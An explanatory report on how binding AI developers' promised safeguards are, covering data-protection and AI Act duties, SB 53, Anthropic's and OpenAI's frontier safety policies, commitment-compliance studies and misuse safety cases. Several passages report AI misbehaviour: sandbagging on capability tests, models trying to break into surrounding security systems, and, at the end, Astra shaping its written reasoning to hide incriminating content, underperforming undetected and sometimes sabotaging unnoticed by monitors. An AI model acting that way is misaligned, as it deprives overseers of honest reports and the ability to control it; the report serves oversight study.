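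Putting safeguards on the drawings that workers use probably also helps. Boxes built into house walls often appear only on a separate ecological plan, so a bricklayer may never learn about them. Chapman and colleagues recommend marking them on the approved drawings of each wall, which would cost very little.

Average scores varied little by type of builder, from 51% for small local firms to 56% for regional ones, and the size of the estate did not matter either. Estates by the same builder sometimes had very different scores. The sample is too small to judge individual companies, but this variation is a reason not to predict what an owner will do at one site from what it did at another.

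Regular inspection is the most plausible remedy, although it is supported by the least direct evidence. Maidstone Council employs an officer to enforce conditions on landscape and ecology. After two years, he was beginning to prosecute developers who had ignored requests to replace dozens of dead trees. The prosecutions ought to encourage other developers to comply, but nobody has published a count of features in Maidstone before and after his appointment.

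Short-term commitments also seem more likely to be carried out than long-term ones. The NRC observed that the commitments its staff had relied on were often short-term, so operators had usually completed them by the time anyone checked. The unfinished commitment from 1979 and the commitment to replace the trees both depended on someone remembering them for years.

### Why the rates do not transfer

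Multiplying the 50% of proposed measures that entered English permits by the 53% of required features found on the ground would not show that developers carry out about a quarter of what they propose. The first figure covers every kind of mitigation, mainly at quarries and waste sites, while the second covers wildlife features on housing estates, most of which received permission at least a decade later. Developers may also carry out some measures that never entered a permit, which the multiplication would count as not carried out.

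Applying one industry's rate to another adds further problems. A builder can sell every house on an estate without installing the promised bat boxes, and the buyers may never notice, whereas a reactor operator has government inspectors on site and depends on its regulator's goodwill for future approvals. Rates also depend on what the safeguards cost and how companies count them. If one company lists "fire safety" as a single measure and another lists each of its 200 sprinklers, their percentages aren't directly comparable.

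An assessor who uses past rates to estimate a risk therefore needs a record from the same industry, under similar enforcement, for safeguards of similar cost. The record should include every promise the owners made, even those they later withdrew, and someone other than the owners should have checked the results. For the warehouse, she could ask the fire service how many local warehouses that promised sprinklers had them working by the agreed date. For AI developers, she would need a count of the safeguards those companies promised and how many they carried out, because the record on English bat boxes is very weak evidence of what AI developers will do.

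## How binding are the safeguards promised for AI systems?

Assessors of AI systems have little record of whether developers kept past commitments, so they have to look more closely at what obliges a developer to act. Most safeguards for the most capable models appear in policies that the developers wrote themselves. Some laws now require such policies, and California can fine a developer that violates its own policy.

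### "Envisaged" and "taken" in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under Article 35, an organisation must write an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Many uses of AI meet this condition. The assessment must list the measures "envisaged" to address the risks. Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before using the data if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken" to reduce it.

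Suppose a hospital plans to have an AI system rank patients by urgency from their records. The risk is high if the system sees names and addresses, so the hospital states in its assessment that it will remove them first. It has envisaged this measure but not yet taken it. On a literal reading, Article 36 would therefore require the hospital to consult the regulator. Almost every other organisation that has to do an assessment would also have to consult, because Article 35 applies only to projects that are likely to be high-risk in the first place.

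Regulators read Article 36 more narrowly. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's national data protection authorities said that an organisation must consult them when the risk remains high after its measures. Britain's regulator, the ICO, gives similar advice. This spares regulators thousands of routine cases, but it lets the hospital decide whether its own plan counts. If the hospital counts its plan to remove names, the assessed risk falls and nobody outside has to review the project. American agencies have a similar incentive when they rely on mitigation to avoid a full environmental study.

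The ICO's template for these assessments partly deals with this. It has the organisation record whether each measure has been approved and add the measures to its project plan with a date and a responsible person. But an approved measure can still be unfinished when the hospital switches the system on. The hospital could solve this problem by stating that the risk is currently high and that no records will enter the system until someone has checked that the names have been removed.

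### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Under Article 9, the provider (usually the company that develops and sells the system) must manage risks throughout the system's life. It must take measures to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable, and for most high-risk systems the provider makes the judgement itself.

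Under Article 9, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot remove, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before release against performance measures it chose beforehand. A safeguard that is planned but not implemented should therefore not count as reducing risk when the system is sold, much as under the standard for medical devices.

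Information and training are weaker safeguards because they depend on the customer. A provider of recruitment software might tell employers to have a person review every rejection. The Act requires employers to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system, so the review has some legal backing. But a provider that treats the review as fully effective needs evidence that busy recruiters actually read the applications.

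These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, including recruitment software. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a safety case that cites Article 9 to guarantee a safeguard relies on a future duty.

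### When a developer's own policy becomes enforceable

Many developers of frontier models publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how the company will identify catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two laws that refer to these frameworks. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

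| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer produces | A framework that meets the code's criteria, sent to the EU's AI Office | A published framework, which must also cover the developer's internal use of its models |
| What makes it enforceable | The Act's own duty to reduce systemic risk, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework |
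| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in some cases | The state attorney general, who has to go to court; the law requires no routine audit |
| Who can change the framework | The developer, but the new version must still meet the code | The developer, which must publish any important change and its reasons within 30 days |

SB 53 makes a company's promise a legal duty only while the promise remains in the company's framework. A developer that cannot finish a safeguard in time can remove it from the framework, publish its reasons and comply with the new version. Framework promises therefore resemble the safety analysis reports of American reactors, which an operator can often change without permission if it follows the rules for changes. Framework promises are enforceable, but because developers can change them on their own, an assessor should treat most of them as promised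 safeguards.

The EU's code gives developers less freedom because the criteria come from outside the company. But signing is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign can try to show that it meets the Act in another way. Signatories are also asked to describe both existing and planned measures, so a framework can include safeguards that are not yet in place.

Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises encourages them to make vague ones. A statement that a company "may consider additional filters" is much harder to break than "we will install a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests." Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. The maximum penalty is also small. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost even the smallest of them no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

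A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic describes its main safety policy as voluntary and addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that one of these, its "frontier compliance framework", contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. The blogger thezvi relays this complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with another that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. If such a bill passed, the penalty for breaking some of these promises could disappear without any company changing its framework.

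### "If the model can do X, we will have Y in place"

Developers cannot build every safeguard in advance, because they do not know what their next model will be able to do. They often make conditional promises instead. Suppose a developer writes that if a model can give a chemistry student significant help in making a nerve agent, the company will have a filter that blocks such help before anyone outside can use the model. The promise works in four steps:

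1. The developer chooses a test that shows whether the model has the ability.
2. It states how well the filter has to work, for instance how many expert attempts to get round it must fail.
3. When a model reaches the threshold, it checks the filter against that standard.
4. If the filter falls short, it holds the model back until the filter is good enough.

The fourth step bars the developer from releasing the model until the filter works, much as a permit can bar drums from a warehouse until the sprinklers work. A missing filter then endangers no one, because the model is not released. The first three steps alone are only a plan to have a filter, and the developer might release the model before the filter is ready.

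The other steps can fail too. The test may miss the ability, particularly if the model performs worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Abilities can also appear sooner than expected, so Stelling and colleagues want developers to set thresholds with a safety margin. They also found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards without specifying them, so the second step names no particular safeguard. An outsider then can't tell whether the filter a company eventually adds is the one it had in mind.

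An assessor should treat a conditionally promised safeguard as committed only if someone other than the developer can hold the model back when the safeguard is late. Otherwise it remains a promise, however firmly the developer words it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old policy as setting out the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable at each capability level, and committing Anthropic to pause if it did not have them.

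The pledge was firm, but Anthropic decided what the safeguards had to achieve. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced detailed lists of safeguards with broader outcomes in October 2024. On 14 May 2025 itDropped sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security level had to stop. Anthropic's reasons were that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round its filters. Those reasons may well be sound, but the company lowered the standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it.

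Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

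The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current filters, access controls and security, or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
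| Replace the scarce specialists needed to create new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires security that can resist most attacks by leading state hackers |
| Automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Show that even a malicious insider with full access could not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe |

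Anthropic is unusually candid in publishing a standard while admitting that it may not meet it. It expects to meet the recommendation in the first row but doesn't guarantee it. For the second and third rows, the difference between the two columns roughly describes the risk that would remain if Anthropic did only what it plans. An assessor should base her estimate on the middle column.

Even the middle column includes some goals. Anthropic sets many of its targets in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and describes them as public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". When it describes its safeguards in a published risk report, it must either keep its practice consistent with the description or report noteworthy changes. This is a disclosure requirement, like the one NEPA imposes on American agencies, so Anthropic can remove a safeguard and still comply if it reports the change.

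The new policy keeps two promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold in the third row, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Under the original policy, a missing safeguard was enough to stop work. Both of the new promises also require evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

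Critics reply that this leaves the public with nothing to hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. He credits earlier versions of the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with the idea that later became law in California and New York, but complains that requirements changed when they were inconvenient.

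Anthropic's worry about careless rivals is legitimate, since a pause by one company would not remove the others' models. But this worry justifies adding an exception to the pledge to pause more than it justifies dropping the pledge. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and allowed itself to resume once it had published evidence that a rival with weaker safeguards was about to overtake it. The burden of proof would then have stayed with Anthropic if it wanted to proceed.

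### What the new policy has produced so far

At least one roadmap goal has become a finished safeguard. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027 at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for getting round the filters. It said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it had run that spring and summer. The entry has a date, a measure of success and a stated level of confidence, which is more than most proposed safeguards have. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and one goal is too little evidence of how often it meets its targets.

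A harder test came on 10 November, when Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It had warned investors that AI could speed up model development so much that the company could not build safeguards fast enough, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic judged the threshold met based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

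The two statements are compatible, but they show how much a safeguard depends on the wording of its trigger. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of any risk report. So a finding about the company's general rate of progress may not lead to a review unless the trust asks for one. The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it is closer to applying, but it also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

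Anthropic did delay its next model that month, moving the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January 2027. It said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident or well-founded concern, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. A company can evidently pause without having pledged to, but an assessor could not have counted on this delay beforehand, and nothing stops Anthropic from ending it early. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

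### Planned safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards to match. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, relies more on internal review. If a model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse, staff must argue in a safety case that their safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and a company body must find the argument adequate before general release.

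OpenAI's rule is clearer about when a safeguard must exist, while Google DeepMind's is clearer about how someone decides whether it is good enough. Both policies also allow the company to take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after publicly confirming that the situation had changed. Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Each policy is reasonable alone, but companies might never adopt the measures if each waits for the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that comparing risk with competitors in this way could weaken standards across the industry.

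OpenAI had to apply its conditional promise in 2026. On 7 August the company said that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model until stricter security controls were met. Some of that work was still on hold eleven days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The pause worked like a hold point in a nuclear project, except that OpenAI itself imposed the hold, set its conditions and lifted it.

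According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework and said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023. Updating the standard is sensible when the models have changed this much, and OpenAI described the new safeguards as tougher. But a company that revises a threshold as its model reaches it can also make the threshold easier to meet. An assessor should compare the new safeguards with those in force before the developer knew the model's test results.

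### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

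Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 51%, so much of the shortfall comes from not adopting practices that at least one company already has. On risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves, the median was 21%, and matching the best practice would have earned 54%.

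Several findings match the tests for a committed safeguard:

- Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development.
- It was often unclear who had the final decision or could veto it.
- No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, so readers had no measurable standard to apply.
- Safeguards against losing control of a model were mostly descriptions of research that the company hoped to do.
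- Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Some commitments had also become weaker in later versions of a framework, often with no explanation.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and scoring still required judgement. The criteria follow a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos also worked on the scoring, and a team with different priorities might have produced different percentages. The quoted wording is harder to dispute because anyone can check it against the frameworks.

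The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it replaced two months later with version 3.0, which might score higher or lower. The study did not look at what companies had done, so its median of 18% does not measure the share of safeguards they carry out.

### Did companies keep their White House commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing what companies have done. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting what the models could and could not do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

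Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussing them with their colleagues.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple had the lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

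Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google met one each. That makes eight out of a possible 48, which matches the 17% average in the paper's abstract but not the 22.9% in its results section.

That 53% equals the share of wildlife features that surveyors found on English housing estates, but the two numbers measure different things. The surveyors visited the estates and could see whether a pond was missing. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found insufficient public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. The study therefore shows how much an outsider could verify, not how many promises the companies broke.

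Some scores are probably too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84%. For vague promises such as "protecting children", the researchers gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the promise. They also could not tell whether a company would have taken the same steps without the commitment.

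Anthropic's scores in the two studies, 80% and 34%, suggest that the wording of a promise matters as much as whether the company keeps it. A company can satisfy a broad promise with a modest action, so it may have a high rate of compliance with a framework that requires very little. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state a specific goal in each future commitment, specify what evidence would show that they had met it, and publish a progress report, for example after six months.

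### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, give an internal team the power to check that the controls work, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole arrangement.

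The companies wrote that they "are committed to doing this", but these safeguards count as promised on the status scale. The accord names the parties and broadly describes the actions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". A signatory could stop its audits without anyone's consent.

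The standards are also loose. "Robust internal controls" could describe almost any monitoring system. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and the companies are to work out standards together at regular meetings. One company's audit could therefore be much easier to pass than another's.

Still, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by providing for someone outside the company to check whether the controls work. Its signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, with a deadline and a penalty, the audits could become committed safeguards. Even without such a law, an assessor can give credit for a control if she has read an auditor's report showing that it works on the model she is assessing. That credit is based on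 the test, so it lasts only until the developer changes the model or the control.

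## How do safety cases for frontier AI treat safeguards and the risk that remains?

An AI developer can sometimes write a safety case that barely mentions safeguards. The developer tests a model, finds that it lacks the abilities it would need to cause a disaster, and argues that release is safe even if people try to misuse it. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument and expected the first safety cases for frontier AI to rely on it. In their sketch, the developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and must write a new safety case once improvements exceed that margin.

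While an inability argument holds, the risk is low with or without a filter, so a broken filter doesn't matter much. Once the argument fails, the safety case depends on the safeguards, and the risk without them may be far higher.

A developer may have little warning that an inability argument no longer holds. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August, having concluded only the night before that it could not rule out that they were critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had not yet shown that Astra had critical abilities, but the burden of proof lies with the developer, so the doubt was enough to defeat an inability argument.

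The developer can then argue that controls would stop the model from causing harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that the methods for making these arguments were not well established, and that developers would come to depend on them as the stakes rose.

A developer might show that it has put in place every safeguard it committed to in its safety framework. Buhl and colleagues don't accept this as a complete safety case, because the developer must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

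### The engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, think that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. None of the cases they examined had been formally peer reviewed, and most concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They want developers to begin the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model.

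Starting early gives the developer a wider choice of safeguards. Before training, the developer can remove material about weapons from the data. After training, it mostly has to rely on teaching the model to refuse, filtering the model's answers and restricting who can use the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, removing data has limits because much dangerous knowledge also has good uses, a model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless material, and users can supply the knowledge themselves. Removing data may be less effective than the later safeguards, but it is harder to reverse, because a developer can switch off a filter in minutes, whereas putting knowledge back into a model takes more training.

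In their case study, Feakins and colleagues use a Goal Structuring Notation diagram to argue that a system will not lead to a catastrophe. They examine two dangers: that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it could appear to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each danger, the diagram has separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, so a reviewer can see whether the whole argument depends on a filter that the developer will add at the end.

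In their example of how a risk owner accepts a remaining risk, the developer cannot fully remove weapons knowledge from the training data. The developer trains the model on human feedback, finds this imperfect, and adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering. Training on human feedback can cause sycophancy, where the model flatters users or agrees with them too readily, and the owner may accept this greater risk.

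This order of work is sensible, but sycophancy is a side effect of the safeguard. The example leaves out how much weapons risk remains, which is what the owner most needs to know. The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, so it can show that a technique works somewhere but not that a developer has applied it to a particular model. An author can, however, use the notation to mark such evidence as a placeholder for more concrete evidence.

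The criticism is also slightly unfair to earlier work. Buhl and colleagues had already advised developers to draft the safety case during development and update it after release, as Feakins and colleagues briefly acknowledge. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has since helped write an example safety case that covers the period after release in detail.

### From a test to an estimate of risk

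*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so the case does not cover governments or well-funded groups. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses, and updates its safeguards every day.

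The developer estimates the remaining risk in five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm.
2. A red team, which is a group paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain useful answers. The developer records how long each member spends and how many requests succeed.
3. A separate team tests how much time a banned user would lose, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results.
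4. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how much extra time the safeguards cost a user.
5. It uses this curve to estimate how many attempts at serious harm would succeed.

For the last step, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. "Uplift" is the extra harm that the assistant makes possible, compared with a world in which the developer never released it:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant

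Each risk is the expected number of attempts a year, multiplied by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. In symbols:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are prepared to spend. (In the paper, the formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This is probably a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for having no assistant.)

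The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r/Q* days without safeguards and *r/Q + E(r)* days with them, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading the safeguards. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some people will have given up by then.

Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt. Eighty of them will spend 30 days on it and 20 will spend 100 days. The safeguards turn 30 days of work into 100. With invented chances of success, the results are:

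| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 100 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.4 |

The assistant adds 3.4 successes a year without safeguards, but only 0.2 with them. The developer has to estimate the risk without safeguards for this calculation, so it could publish that figure with almost no extra work. Yet the main claim in the example safety case covers only the risk with safeguards.

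### What the developer measures and what it assumes

The red team's results are the best-supported part of the estimate. Most of the other inputs are expert judgements.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, which the developer extends to longer periods |
| Time lost to bans | A separate test, which experts adjust for illegal methods the team cannot try |
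| Help the assistant gives without safeguards | Expert estimates that draw on tests of the model's abilities |
| Number of attempts, damage from each, and time people will spend | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |

A mistake about the number of attempts can matter as much as a weak filter, and more red-teaming would not reveal it. If the limit in the invented example were one extra success a year, the safeguarded assistant would pass with 0.2 when 100 people tried. If 1,000 people tried, the figure would be 2 and the assistant would fail, even though the safeguards had performed just as well.

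Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, such as the assumption that time is the only means by which the assistant affects risk. They argue that a developer can compensate with cautious values. For instance, it can hire red-team members who are more skilled than most novices and pay them well for success. But they warn that overly cautious estimates may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

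The safeguards in the test may also differ from those in the product. In the example, the test version is updated after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, while the product is updated only every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts who judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three successful requests a day. If those experts are wrong, the test could make the product's safeguards look stronger than they are.

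### When a safeguard weakens after release

A filter that passes every test before release may fail later. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* predicts that people will find new ways around safeguards and that more people will try. Clymer and colleagues therefore give their developer three policies: release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keep testing it afterwards, and, if the risk is forecast to exceed the limit, correct the problem within a month of the forecast. The correction could be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricted access to the assistant.

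Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. The risk rises gradually, because a novice still needs time to do harm, and it takes three months to reach the limit, so a developer that acts within one month would be in time. But the simulation assumes that the discovery does not lead more people to attempt harm, though a well-publicised weakness might. One month would also be too long for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out, a problem they leave open.

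The simulation also describes what would happen if the safeguards failed completely, which many safety cases leave out. It gives the authority a fallback to consider and estimates how much time the developer would have to use it.

The example is weaker on whether the developer will act. It cites the developer's own policies to support the claims that the developer will correct problems within a month and that safeguards will stay in place. For the second claim, it adds that no outsider seems likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. But the developer could remove them, perhaps to save money or reduce customer complaints. In an actual safety case, these would be promised safeguards unless someone else had to agree to any change.

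Some safeguards need more ongoing work than others. Once a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, that training remains part of the model. But rewards for reporting weaknesses last only while the developer pays them, and daily updates need staff to make them. An assessor can credit the training for the version that the developer tested, but should credit the ongoing work only for as long as someone is obliged to do it.

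According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic published a report on its Claude 4 safeguards that explained their design, argued that the remaining risk was low enough, and set operating requirements for keeping the safeguards effective. Publishing these requirements makes it easier to notice when the argument no longer holds. They are still promises if Anthropic can change them alone, but readers at least know which promises the argument depends on.

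Developers sometimes withdraw access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a long-running model that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, improved the model's training, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The pause affected users inside OpenAI, so it is only modest evidence that the company would act as quickly if a pause cut off millions of paying customers.

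### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. Its announcements are not a formal safety case, but they do argue that safeguards make a dangerous model acceptable to release. The safeguards had different statuses:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's account in September 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | In place |
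| Monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions | It covers all external use in which Astra operates tools | In place, with a known weakness |
| Restricted access to advanced cyber abilities | A small group of testers has access first, and others will follow | In place, but OpenAI plans to relax it |
| A common system for rating ways round safeguards | OpenAI is working on it with other companies | Promised |
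| Ways to check a model's aims without relying on its written reasoning | OpenAI stresses the need to develop them | Proposed |

None of these counts as committed, because OpenAI named no one outside the company who must agree to a change, either in its announcement of 1 September or in its summary two days later. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California and EU law in mind, OpenAI also expects to revise its approach as its processes and the rules change.

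Any assessment that relies on restricted access should state when that reliance expires. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that it would adjust them to reduce interruptions. Those changes may help security researchers doing legitimate work, but an assessor who credits the restriction today should not assume it will be as strict next year.

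OpenAI disclosed that without safeguards, and with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also tested whether its models would try to break into surrounding security systems instead of completing a difficult task. With the cyber safeguards unable to intervene, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These results are useful because they don't depend on a filter to catch the attempt. But even if a model makes no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3%.

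Astra's 91.5% refusal rate means that it failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in those tests, though other safeguards might still have stopped them. The layers may not fail independently, just as a fire crew and sprinklers can fail together if they share a water main. Partly for this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

### A monitor that the model can sometimes evade

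Monitoring is meant to catch harmful behaviour that training has failed to prevent. OpenAI's monitors check Astra's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring has become harder, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

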